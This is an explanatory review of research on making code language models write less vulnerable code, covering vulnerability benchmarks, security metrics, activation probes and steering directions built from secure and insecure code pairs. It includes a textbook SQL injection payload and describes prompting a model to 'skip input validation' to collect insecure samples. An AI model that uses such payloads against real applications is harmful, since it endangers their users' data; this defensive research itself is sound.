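# Reducing insecure code generation by editing a code model's internal representations

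## Insecure generated code and how repairs to it are measured

A code language model is a neural network that completes a partial program or writes one from a description. Much of the code these models write does what the user asked but has flaws an attacker could exploit. One line of research, most of it from 2025 and 2026, tries to reduce these flaws by changing either the numbers the model computes as it writes or a small part of its stored parameters. Whether these repairs succeed depends a good deal on how researchers count insecure code.

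A typical flaw appears in a task that Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, adapted for their tests. The model receives the beginning of a small Python web application, with a comment asking it to delete a subscriber's email address from a database when someone opens the "unsubscribe" page. The address arrives from the visitor's browser in a variable named `email`. One obvious way to finish the program joins that variable into the database command as text:

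`"DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"`

With an ordinary address this works. A visitor who sends `' OR '1'='1` in place of an address turns the condition into one that holds for every row, and the application deletes all its users. The safe version, a parameterised query, keeps the command and the data apart:

`execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))`

Here the database compares the visitor's input with the stored addresses and never runs it as a command. The two programs differ by a few characters, and both pass a test that only checks whether the right address was removed.

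The flaw is SQL injection, or CWE-089 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's standard numbered list of software weaknesses. Each number stands for one kind of mistake, or vulnerability class. CWE-079 is cross-site scripting, where unescaped input ends up in a web page; CWE-022 is path traversal, where input selects a file the visitor should not reach; CWE-502 is unsafe deserialisation, where a program unpacks untrusted data without checking it. Researchers label their test tasks with these numbers and use them to separate the weaknesses a repair targets from those not used to develop it.

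### How often models write vulnerable code

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) compares 32 models on 119 short tasks covering 31 CWE numbers. Each model attempted each task 100 times from a prompt that did not mention security. The researchers then ran the programs against functional tests and an input crafted to trigger the weakness. Among the newest flagship models of the seven families, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was about 30%, so there has been progress, but no family's share was close to zero.

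Veracode (2026) reported a higher figure in the same month. It tested 18 models on four vulnerability classes and found vulnerable code in 38% of the tasks, down from 44% in July. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, passed 73% of the security checks. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and four classes are a narrow sample. The differences between classes are more informative than the average. Models avoided SQL injection in 84% of cases but avoided log injection (CWE-117, where a visitor can forge entries in a program's log) in only 13%.

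Santos de Moura and colleagues also found log injection rates near the maximum in almost every model. Veracode attributes such failures to the difficulty of following data through several functions, but Santos de Moura and colleagues read the failing programs and found that the code wrote the visitor's message into the log without removing line breaks. Their tasks involve a single function, so there was little data flow to follow, and this omission is the better explanation, at least on those tasks. A model that can write the missing step but usually leaves it out is a more promising candidate for repair than one that cannot write it.

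Interventions inside a model require access to its weights, and researchers have mostly tried them on open models of 3 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the flagships. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any repair, a checker flagged 32.9% of its answers on path traversal tasks, 54.9% on cross-site scripting and 64.7% on unsafe deserialisation. These rates are not directly comparable with the flagship figures, which come from different tasks and a different checker. Even so, they show that a repair has much more room to help in Llama than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

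### Inside a code model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far. Surrounding software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the unsubscribe task, the safety of the whole program can depend on the token after `WHERE email =`, because a question mark leads towards the parameterised query and a quotation mark towards the injectable one.

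Llama-3.1-8B passes text through a stack of 32 layers to make a prediction. It first turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer reads that list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running list is called the residual stream, and the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token are called activations.

A layer does its work in two steps. First come the attention heads, 32 parallel units per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, which move information between tokens. While the model writes the database command, for instance, a head could bring forward from several lines earlier the fact that `email` came out of a web request. Then a small network known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's list separately. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, set this out as a pair of sums. With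 r for the residual stream entering a layer and r′ for the stream leaving it, and with 32 heads, they amount to

m = r + h₁(r) + h₂(r) + … + h₃₂(r)

r′ = m + MLP(m)

where each h is the contribution of one head, which also draws on the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final token into the probabilities for the next one. Because every component adds to the stream, an outsider can add to it too. Software that runs the model can put one more list of 4,096 numbers into the sum at any layer, and all later layers will compute with the result.

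The weights are the stored numbers, about eight billion in this model, that determine what each head and each MLP does. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while the model computes new activations for each token it reads or writes.

There are two broad ways to change what a model writes. The more familiar is fine-tuning, which continues training the model's weights on selected examples, such as secure programs, until its output changes. Fine-tuning can be expensive, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* that its broad changes to the weights can damage unrelated coding ability.

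The other way is to intervene inside the model. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector to the activations during generation and leave the weights unchanged. The vector is a repair direction because it points from insecure towards secure code. In model editing, they change a small, chosen set of weights to alter one behaviour without a full training run. Wendlinger and colleagues, among others, found that activations often distinguish secure from insecure code even while the model is writing the insecure version, which is encouraging for both approaches.

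### Deciding whether a program is secure

Yan and Yao and Sun and colleagues all judge security mainly with CodeQL, a static analyser. Such a tool examines source code without running it and looks for patterns that its rules associate with particular CWE numbers. It is cheap enough to apply to thousands of programs. The usual score is the vulnerability rate:

V = outputs the checker flags / all outputs

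A static analyser can only flag what its rules describe. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the developers of SecurityEval, an early benchmark, compared CodeQL with manual inspection on code from the assistant GitHub Copilot. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, and the human inspectors found it in 73.84%. Other tools do better; the detector in the CyberSecEval benchmark found 79% of the flaws that people had marked. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes a program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, with a command-injection flaw (CWE-078) that CodeQL missed under both its default and its extended rules. Static analysers also flag code that no attacker could exploit.

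Yan and Yao therefore advise reading V as the rate of detectable vulnerabilities. If CodeQL misses the same fraction of flaws before and after a repair, V still gives the correct proportional change, but that fraction may not stay the same. Yan and Yao use CodeQL both to sort the programs from which they build their repair direction and to score the outcome. This direction might move the model towards secure code, or partly towards insecure code that CodeQL's rules do not cover, and V would fall in either case.

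Running the program under attack avoids this problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues did this, as does *BaxBench*, a benchmark in which models write complete web back ends that are then attacked with working exploits. On average, the exploits succeeded against around half of the correct programs from each model, though those models are now old. Dynamic tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to write, so a program that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

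The choice of checker may matter a great deal for some languages. *The Language of Security* (2026) detected vulnerabilities in 37% to 41% of the Python programs from three open models, 6% to 10% of the Java programs, and about 1% of the C programs. In the attack tests of Santos de Moura and colleagues, C was the most vulnerable of the five main languages for 27 of 32 models. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the checker may not be the cause of the difference. Still, 1% seems suspiciously low for C, which is known for memory errors.

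### Counting outputs that are both secure and correct

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. Any measure of repair therefore has to include correctness, which researchers usually establish by running unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's behaviour. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs passes. If a model produces n outputs for a prompt and c of them pass, then

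pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

averaged over all prompts. The fraction is the probability that k outputs drawn at random all fail. For k = 1 the expression shrinks to something simpler:

pass@1 = average over prompts of c / n

Fu and colleagues extended this to security. If sp is the number of outputs that pass both the unit tests and the security check, then

secure-pass@1 = average over prompts of sp / n

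The joint rate is the share of outputs that are both secure and functionally correct. It reflects the situation of a developer who asks once and uses the result. Santos de Moura and colleagues call this rate func-sec@1, and their 13% and 28% are the pass rate minus the joint rate.

Much of the literature reports something else, the security ratio:

security ratio = secure outputs / (all outputs − outputs that do not compile − duplicates)

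Removing duplicate programs distorts the security ratio, the share of generated programs that are secure. Fu and colleagues describe a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once. After de-duplication, one vulnerable and one secure program remain, so the ratio is 50%, although a developer would receive secure code only one time in ten. The distortion grows when researchers sample at low temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens and so produce more duplicates.

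Excluding code that does not compile matters more when judging repairs, because programs broken by a repair drop out of the denominator. Suppose a model writes 100 different programs for a task. All of them compile, 60 are correct, 60 are secure and 40 are both. An intervention then stops 30 of the programs from compiling and makes the rest slightly more secure. The figures below are invented, and assume that the checker does not flag programs that do not compile.

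| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that compile | 100 | 70 |
| Correct programs | 60 | 45 |
| Secure programs among those that compile | 60 | 56 |
| Programs both correct and secure | 40 | 36 |
| Security ratio | 60% | 80% |
| Vulnerability rate V | 40% | 14% |
| Secure share of the correct programs | 67% | 80% |
| Correctness times non-vulnerable share, C(1 − V) | 36% | 38.7% |
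| secure-pass@1 | 40% | 36% |

Every security measure improves except the last, and the last is the one that reflects what a developer would get.

Real methods show the same pattern. SVEN, a fine-tuning method from 2023, trains a short prefix for the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fu and colleagues applied it to CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and measured a security ratio of 71.91%, about 18 points above the untreated model. Secure-pass@1 rose by about 3 points to 29.14%, and pass@1 fell by nearly 7 points. One of the treated model's answers contained only comments, which counts as a success under the security ratio. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* describes a similar output from another model under a different defence, which contained only the import line and the function declaration.

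*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) applied a stricter standard, requiring programs to pass both several analysers and the functional tests. CodeQL alone rated 66.3% of SVEN's programs secure, but only 7.0% were secure and working under the stricter standard. SafeCoder, another fine-tuning method, dropped from 54.6% to 10.2%. Part of the drop comes from the additional analysers and part from requiring working code, since between 37% and 60% of all outputs did not work.

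Yan and Yao avoid the shrinking denominator by computing V over all outputs. They also report correctness C and summarise the two as the product C(1 − V). This product equals the joint rate only if correctness and security are independent, which is not guaranteed. In the earlier example of 60 correct and 60 secure programs out of 100, the number that are both can range from 20 to 60, depending on how much the two groups overlap, but the product always gives 36. In general, if S = 1 − V is the secure share, the joint rate lies between max(0, C + S − 1) and min(C, S).

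For the untreated Llama model on path traversal, where C is 72.9% and V is 32.9%, these bounds allow a joint rate from 40.0% to 67.1%, and the product is 48.9%. For cross-site scripting the range is much narrower, 35.3% to 45.1%, because correctness is 90.2%, which leaves little room for the overlap to vary. Broken code that never reaches the dangerous operation is secure but incorrect, which can make the product too high. Hard tasks can make it too low if they produce code that is both incorrect and insecure. A repair can also change the overlap, so a rise in the product does not establish a rise in the joint rate, as the table shows.

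Studies also differ in how they measure C. Yan and Yao had the language model GPT-4.1 judge correctness and compared its judgments with a human annotator's on 100 outputs per class. Agreement was close (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Sun and colleagues measured correctness mainly on HumanEval, a set of 164 general Python exercises, and security on a separate set of prompts. A joint rate of correctness and security cannot be calculated from rates measured on different prompts, so they also ran an evaluation on CodeGuard+ to obtain one.

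CodeGuard+, built by Fu and colleagues, has 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ that cover 34 CWE numbers. Each prompt comes with unit tests, so the same output is checked for both security and correctness. SeCodePLT, called SecCodePLT until a recent revision, covers 44 risk categories and can sort each program as failing, working but insecure, or working and secure. The original release was in Python, and the revision added C/C++ and Java.

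Yan and Yao used 274 SeCodePLT questions divided among five vulnerability classes, four of which have only 51 questions each. In a class of that size, one answer changes the rate by about two points, and the sampling error for a rate near one half is roughly 14 points in either direction.

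## What code models already encode about vulnerabilities

Steering and model editing both assume that a code model encodes information that distinguishes secure from insecure code but does not use it when generating code. If the information were missing, there would be no internal signal to strengthen, and only further training could help.

The behaviour of current systems fits the premise. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested frontier coding agents in real C and C++ projects where some of the existing code was insecure, and found that every agent copied flaws from the code around it. Their security pass rate was 25% to 49% lower when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure, yet the agents often recognised the resulting flaws when they reviewed their work. In 76.5% of cases they attributed the bad choice to following the existing code. These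 explanations are weak evidence about the cause, but the copying itself is well measured. *SecReason* (2026) reports a similar result for six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Across 173 tasks, mentioning security in the reasoning did not reliably prevent insecure code in the answer.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, describes a "knowledge–actuation gap" between a model's score on questions about secure coding and its secure-pass@1. The gap is real, but it somewhat overstates how much security knowledge models leave unused, because programs that fail their ordinary unit tests also lower secure-pass@1.

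### Training a probe

To look for the missing knowledge inside a model, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. The model itself stays unchanged. They start from contrast pairs, each a secure and an insecure version of code for the same task. They run every program through the model, record the residual stream at one layer and one token (usually the last), and label the recording "secure" or "vulnerable". If s₁, s₂ and so on are the recorded numbers, a linear probe computes

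z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where p is the estimated probability that the program is vulnerable. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that −log p is small for vulnerable programs and −log(1 − p) is small for secure ones. Researchers usually repeat this at many layers and keep the layer that works best.

Probes are kept simple because a large classifier could piece together an answer from weak clues scattered through the activations, and its success would then tell us little about the model. Even a linear probe can mislead, though. It has thousands of weights, one for each number in the residual stream, and often only a hundred or so training examples. With more weights than examples, it can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so only its score on unseen programs is informative. That score is also suspect if a contrast pair is split between the training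 and test sets.

Good accuracy on unseen programs shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations separates code labeled vulnerable from code labeled secure on similar data. It doesn't show which feature of the code the sum tracks, or whether the model uses that feature to choose its next token. Researchers can only find out whether the model uses it by changing the activations and observing the output.

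Accuracy depends on a cut-off, usually p = 0.5. Many studies report the AUC instead (the area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), which needs no cut-off:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one

A probe that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

### Asking a model and reading its activations

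Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, compared the two ways of finding out what a model knows. They used programs from the contrast pairs released with SVEN. The programs covered nine vulnerability classes, and half were secure and half vulnerable. To ask a model directly, they described the class, gave four labelled examples and asked for a yes-or-no answer about a new program. The 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen2.5-Coder models scored 51%, 49% and 40%, where guessing would score 50%. The 14B model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time. Claude, the only closed model tested, correctly identified 63% of the vulnerable programs but only 43% of the secure ones.

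Linear probes on the activations of the same three Qwen models scored 69%, 79% and 82%. Larger, non-linear probes did no better overall. These activations came from prompts that included the labelled examples. Without the examples, the linear probes scored 66%, 68% and 75%. The lower figures are probably more relevant to code generation, since developers do not supply labelled examples when they ask for a program.

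The results for individual classes show where the low scores for direct questions came from. The first two columns of figures give the percentage accuracy of the 7B model when asked directly, with flawed and secure code shown separately, and the last two give that of the probes.

| Class | Asked, flawed code (7B) | Asked, secure code (7B) | Probe (7B) | Probe (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 path traversal | 43 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
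| CWE-078 command injection | 66 | 72 | 90 | 90 |
| CWE-079 cross-site scripting | 44 | 42 | 90 | 100 |
| CWE-089 SQL injection | 1 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| CWE-125 out-of-bounds read | 12 | 77 | 60 | 60 |
| CWE-190 integer overflow | 8 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| CWE-416 use after free | 2 | 96 | 70 | 80 |
| CWE-476 null pointer | 13 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| CWE-787 out-of-bounds write | 15 | 73 | 80 | 80 |

The last five classes are mostly C code, and on these the 7B model tended to answer "secure" whatever code it was shown. The probe on the same model averaged 72% on these classes, against 88% on the four mostly Python classes. The accuracies for individual classes are unreliable. They vary in steps of ten points, which suggests about ten test programs per class, and nine correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 98%. Yu and colleagues also seem to have swapped the captions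 on two versions of their per-class probe results. The figures above are from the version whose averages match the 79% and 82% in their main text.

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) used a stricter design on five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The probes were trained on SVEN's pairs for the four mostly Python classes, and no project had code in both the training and test sets. The probes reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85 on those classes, while the same models scored 49% to 52% when asked. Wiryadi also tested the probes on 147 publicly disclosed Python vulnerabilities of other types, each of which its developers had fixed by changing one function. The probes scored the flawed function higher than its fix in 61% to 67% of cases, which is above chance but considerably weaker than the result on the SVEN classes.

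Part of the gap between asking a model and probing it comes from how one reads the answer. When Wiryadi used the model's written answer, the flawed function and its fix got the same verdict in 72% to 97% of cases. The probability of "yes" differed slightly between the two, so it could be used to rank them. After step-by-step reasoning, that probability ranked between 45% and 58% of pairs correctly. The probes did better on all five models, but their lead over step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one. Some of the information that a probe recovers is therefore also in the output probabilities, but is lost when only the written answer is used.

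### Ranking two programs and judging one

The evidence from C code is more mixed. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) probed eight models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on thousands of C programs and their fixes. Probes that classified single programs as vulnerable or not reached an AUC of at most 0.648. Melo and colleagues then computed the average difference between the models' representations of flawed and fixed programs, and compared the programs in each pair along this direction. In 87% to 88% of unseen pairs, the flawed program lay further towards the vulnerable end than its fix.

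An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose three flawed programs score 9, 5 and 1 along the direction, and their fixes score 8, 4 and 0. Every flawed program scores higher than its own fix, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But across all nine combinations of a flawed program and a fix, the flawed program scores higher in only six, an AUC of 0.67, and no cut-off separates the two groups. The groups overlap because unrelated programs differ far more from each other than a program differs from its patched version.

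Steering adds a difference to the activations, and the difference within pairs is fairly consistent. A detector has to decide whether a single program needs repair without a paired program for comparison, which is much harder, at least in C. Wiryadi's preliminary probes also performed at chance on vulnerability classes that occur mainly in C and C++.

Even the 87% calls for caution, because a security patch often adds something, such as a length check, so a direction shared by most pairs may partly follow the presence of additional checks. Directions that Melo and colleagues computed from one family of flaws correctly ranked, on average, 83.9% of the pairs from other families. That would happen if the models had a general representation of risk, but also if patches of all kinds tended to look alike.

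### Signals while the model writes

The probes above read finished programs. Wendlinger and colleagues wanted to know what happens during generation. They computed a security direction v from contrast pairs and compared it with the activations a of each token at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the cosine similarity:

alignment = (v · a) / (|v| |a|)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Wendlinger and colleagues compare a secure function for storing passwords with a version that uses MD5, an outdated hash function that makes stolen passwords easy to guess. The three tokens with the highest cosines are all in the secure function, and some tokens in the insecure function have strongly negative cosines. They call the model "aware" of such flaws, but that is a strong claim to base on negative cosines, and one pair of functions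 does not establish how often the cosine drops when a model produces a flaw.

Their second test is more convincing. The model read a secure and an insecure version of a program, labeled (A) and (B) in random order, followed by an answer that was just one of the letters. At layer 15, the activations for that letter formed two groups, depending on whether it stood for the secure or the insecure version. Because the order was random, the letter alone did not indicate which version was secure, so the model must have carried that information forward from the code.

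Wendlinger and colleagues also found signs that the model separates kinds of flaw. They recorded last-token activations for insecure programs only and plotted them in two dimensions. Four groups (unsafe use of `eval`, unsafe deserialisation, memory errors and missing input checks) formed visible clusters. A linear classifier on the two-dimensional data reached its best F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, at layers 13 and 14 (0.70 and 0.72). This does not support their claim that the clusters appear around layers 20 to 25, where the classifier scored 0.44 to 0.48, hardly better than the 0.41 at layer 1.

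There is nevertheless good evidence that models distinguish types of flaw. Melo and colleagues' probes told one CWE number from another with a median AUC of 0.877. It is less clear which layers carry the strongest signal, even for the simpler distinction between secure and insecure code. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues found it strongest in the intermediate layers and weaker near the output, but Yu and colleagues' probes worked best at the last layer.

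### Can a model name the flaw when asked?

A model may write code that is open to SQL injection, then identify, explain and fix the flaw when asked whether the code is secure. Sandoval (2026) names this problem in *The Format-Reliability Gap* and argues that the model registers the risky pattern in its early layers, but that the signal has no effect until the last layer, where the pressure to produce fluent code in the expected format outweighs it. He reports that steering with one vector per vulnerability type reduced insecure output by up to 74%. He leaves open whether the mechanism is stable across architectures and model sizes.

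This appears to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose models could not tell flawed from secure code when asked. Other studies support Sandoval's findings. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether five models could recognise flaws in code they had generated earlier, using flaws that formal verification had proved real. The models recognised 70 of 89, with Mistral Large recognising all 17 in its own code and GPT-4o 12 of 18. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, and 16 had F1 scores above 80% at detecting vulnerable code, although all 20 also wrote it.

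Much of the conflict comes from the test sets. Every program in the review test of *Broken by Default* was vulnerable, so a model that always raised the alarm would have had a perfect score. The programs that Mou and colleagues used were not much more balanced. Their figures indicate that 477 of 531 were vulnerable, in which case a model that answers "vulnerable" every time gets

F1 = (2 × 477) / (477 + 531) = 94.6%

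Two of the 20 models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, caught every flaw and scored 94.64%, which means they flagged every program. GPT-4o scored 94.62%. CodeLlama-7B, an open code model, was tested in both studies. In Mou and colleagues' study, it caught 98% of the vulnerable programs. In Yu and colleagues' study, which used a balanced set, it caught 64% of the vulnerable programs and cleared only 10% of the secure ones. Its tendency to answer "vulnerable" looks like expertise in the first study but makes it worse than guessing in the second.

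Naming the type of flaw is a harder test, because giving the same answer every time does not help. GPT-4o named the right type for 43% of Mou and colleagues' programs, and CodeLlama-7B did so for 11%.

Model size probably explains some of the remaining difference. *Broken by Default* used larger, general-purpose models, and the agents that reviewed their own work in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* were frontier systems, so their ability to recognise a flaw may well be genuine. Yu and colleagues mostly tested code models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Sandoval's account doesn't give the models, the prompts or a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell which group his result belongs with. The fairest test is to ask about a flawed program and its fix separately and require both answers to be right. Wiryadi's models passed it on only 1% to 13% of pairs. For small open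 models, which are the ones researchers have mostly tried to repair, the evidence for hidden knowledge therefore comes much more from the probes than from what the models can explain.

### Surface tokens or a grasp of risk

The probes may also be detecting particular tokens rather than a representation of risk. A vulnerable C program may call `gets`, which reads input of any length, where the secure version calls `fgets`, which takes a limit. A probe that had only learned to spot the token `gets` would do well on such pairs even if the model did not represent risk. Wendlinger and colleagues themselves note that flaws in code tend to sit in a single token, such as the name of an insecure function. Shared tokens could also explain why flaw types cluster, since programs with unsafe deserialisation share certain function names and programs that misuse `eval` all contain the word. They could explain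 the password example too, because "MD5" appears in only one of the two functions.

Wiryadi's results suggest that the objection is partly right. Function names learned from SQL injection or path traversal should help little with unfamiliar types of flaw, and the probes did become weak on those. But they stayed above chance in all five models, so they must have learned more than the cues of the four training classes. A direct test would compare programs that use a dangerous function harmlessly, such as `os.system` running a fixed command, with programs whose only flaw is a missing check. A probe that detects risk should flag only the second kind.

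A direction that tracks surface tokens such as function names could still help with repair, for example by pushing a model from `gets` to `fgets`. It would be less likely to make the model add a missing check, or to help with vulnerability classes whose dangerous functions were absent from the contrast pairs.

One way around the objection is to probe the model before it has written any code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) did this in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* with three open models of 30 to 70 billion parameters. They made tiny random changes to the prompts of CWEval, a benchmark in five languages that tests each program for both function and security. Each change replaced one character, replaced three, or swapped a whole token for a similar one. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a task description led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to leave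 out the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its destination folder.

Sternfeld and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the resulting program would be both functional and secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and vulnerability class, leaving out combinations in which fewer than 10% of the changes altered the result. The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each model and varied with the kind of fix the vulnerability class requires.

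| Kind of fix | Mean AUC | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a check or a transformation between untrusted input and its use | 0.753 | resource exhaustion, 0.857 | XPath injection, 0.640 |
| Change one literal or keyword, such as an algorithm or a key size | 0.674 | AES encryption, 0.761 | DSA signatures, 0.584 |

The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall shape of a function before it starts writing, including whether the function will check its input, but chooses a single literal only when it reaches that point. The exceptions fit this explanation. The AES task belongs to the second group, but its secure fix takes several statements, and the fix for XPath injection changes only the query string and its arguments.

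These probes cannot have relied on an unsafe function name, because there was no code yet, but they may have relied on other shortcuts. The altered prompts in the training and test sets were variants of the same task, with up to 18 changes to any one token, so a probe could do fairly well by learning which words of that task are sensitive. The probes also predicted the joint outcome, not security alone, and probes that predicted only whether the program would work showed the same pattern across the two groups. The contrast may therefore have more to do with how models plan code in general than with how they represent security. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the classes into the two groups by hand and used a single benchmark. They propose repeating the probing while the model writes. If their explanation is right, this should recover the missing signal for the one-literal flaws.

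Evidence that a model contains a security signal can also fit a second explanation, in which insecure code comes from a harmful pattern that is too strong rather than useful knowledge that is too weak. *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* concludes that models learn vulnerability patterns explicitly and actively use them when they generate code. Steering does not depend on which explanation is correct, because adding a repair direction strengthens the secure signal and weakens the insecure one at the same time.

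## Building a repair direction from pairs of secure and insecure code

Most repair directions come from a single subtraction. Researchers run secure and insecure examples through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of a(x⁺) over the secure examples) − (mean of a(x⁻) over the insecure examples)

where a(x) stands for the recorded activations of example x. Researchers call v the difference of means. If the examples are contrast pairs, v is also the average of the differences d = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻) within the pairs, which makes it easier to see what goes into it. The two endings of the unsubscribe program, for instance, share the web framework, the page address and the variable `email`, so most of what the model computes about those cancels. The switch from joined text to a parameterised query remains, along with anything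 else that changed at the same time.

Averaging over many pairs shrinks accidental differences, such as a longer variable name in one program, because they point different ways in different pairs. Differences that recur across pairs remain, so if secure programs tend to be longer because they contain an extra check, v will also point towards longer programs. The repair direction therefore depends largely on which examples the researchers give the model and the tokens at which they record its activations.

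### Where the pairs come from

Four steering methods apply this subtraction to very different material. Wendlinger and colleagues built SCS-Code, Sandoval and co-authors built Surgical Repair, and Yan and Yao built DuoSteer. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) introduced CrypSteer, which targets mistakes in using cryptographic libraries.

| Method | What differs within a pair | Where researchers record activations | Pairs behind the direction |
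|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-Code | The letter of the chosen program, (A) or (B) | At the letter | 50 |
| Surgical Repair | An instruction asking for a secure or an insecure implementation | At the last token of the instruction | 144 in Lu and colleagues' version |
| DuoSteer | Two answers that the target model wrote to one prompt | Average over the whole answer | Up to 4,260, across five classes |
| CrypSteer | One cryptographic choice in otherwise matching programs | Average over the program after its imports | 48,000 |

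To confine the contrast to one token, Wendlinger and colleagues reused the prompts from their layer-15 test, which ask the model to choose between programs (A) and (B). They subtracted the activations at the insecure program's letter from those at the secure program's letter. The text before the letter is identical, so each difference comes from one known position, and the researchers don't have to guess which of several hundred tokens in a program holds the relevant signal.

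If the secure program were always (A), the average difference would contain the full difference between the letters, which Wendlinger and colleagues believe accounts for the largest variation in these activations. The random order prevents this because the letter difference is added in some pairs and subtracted in others, but with few pairs it cancels only roughly. For example, if the secure program is (A) in 28 of 50 pairs and (B) in 22, an ordinary outcome of random shuffling, 12% of the letter difference stays in the average. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method for a comparison, they made the secure program (A) in exactly half the pairs.

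Adding pairs beyond the first fifty barely changed the vector. The pairs came from a synthetic dataset with more than 400 vulnerable programs and their corrected versions for each language. However, a stable vector does not necessarily represent security. The question contains no reference to security, so the model may be picking out whichever program looks like better code overall. For comparison, Wendlinger and colleagues built another direction from working programs and copies with subtle bugs added. Its cosine with the security direction was 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, so in some code models the security direction partly tracks general correctness. They welcome the overlap because steering towards one property should then help the other.

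Surgical Repair uses pairs of instructions without code. Both instructions request the same function, one with a secure implementation and the other with an insecure one. For example, a pair might ask for a function that hashes a file with SHA-256 and one that does so with SHA-1, an outdated algorithm. The researchers take the difference between the model's activations at the last token, before it has written anything. The resulting direction reflects what the user has requested. It will improve the code written for ordinary prompts only if a request for secure code and the model's own tendency to write it affect the same activations.

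There is some evidence that security hints in a prompt shift a model's activations in a different direction from the one built from code pairs. Yan and Yao added such hints to their prompts and measured the shift at the attention heads they steer. In all five vulnerability classes, it was sizeable but almost perpendicular to the direction from their code pairs. The more general study *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for building steering vectors. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but no type clearly steered better than the others. All seven worked on average, though each often moved individual answers the wrong way.

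For DuoSteer, Yan and Yao built pairs of secure and insecure code from the outputs of the model they wanted to repair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it coding tasks from four existing collections, each once as written and once with an added instruction such as "skip input validation". The model answered each version ten times, and CodeQL labelled the answers as safe or vulnerable. After removing duplicates, Yan and Yao had 9,342 pairs, which they call CodeSec-Pairs. In 4,260 of these, both programs answer the original prompt. In the other 5,082, the safe program answers the original prompt and the vulnerable one answers the prompt with the added instruction.

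Yan and Yao build the repair direction only from the 4,260 pairs in which both answers come from the same prompt. When a pair spans two prompts, the activations also differ because one prompt told the model to be careless, and the direction would include that difference. They use the mixed pairs only to find influential attention heads. They needed these pairs because plain prompts produced few vulnerable answers in some classes, including unsafe deserialisation and code injection (CWE-094, where a program runs a visitor's input as code). The number of same-prompt pairs ranges from 393 for improper certificate validation (CWE-295, where a program fails to verify the server it connects to) to 1,723 for cross-site scripting.

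Pairs of answers that the model wrote to the same prompt most closely match the conditions in which the repair will be used. They are also the noisiest, because the two answers can differ in structure, names and length as well as security, and CodeQL will mislabel some of them.

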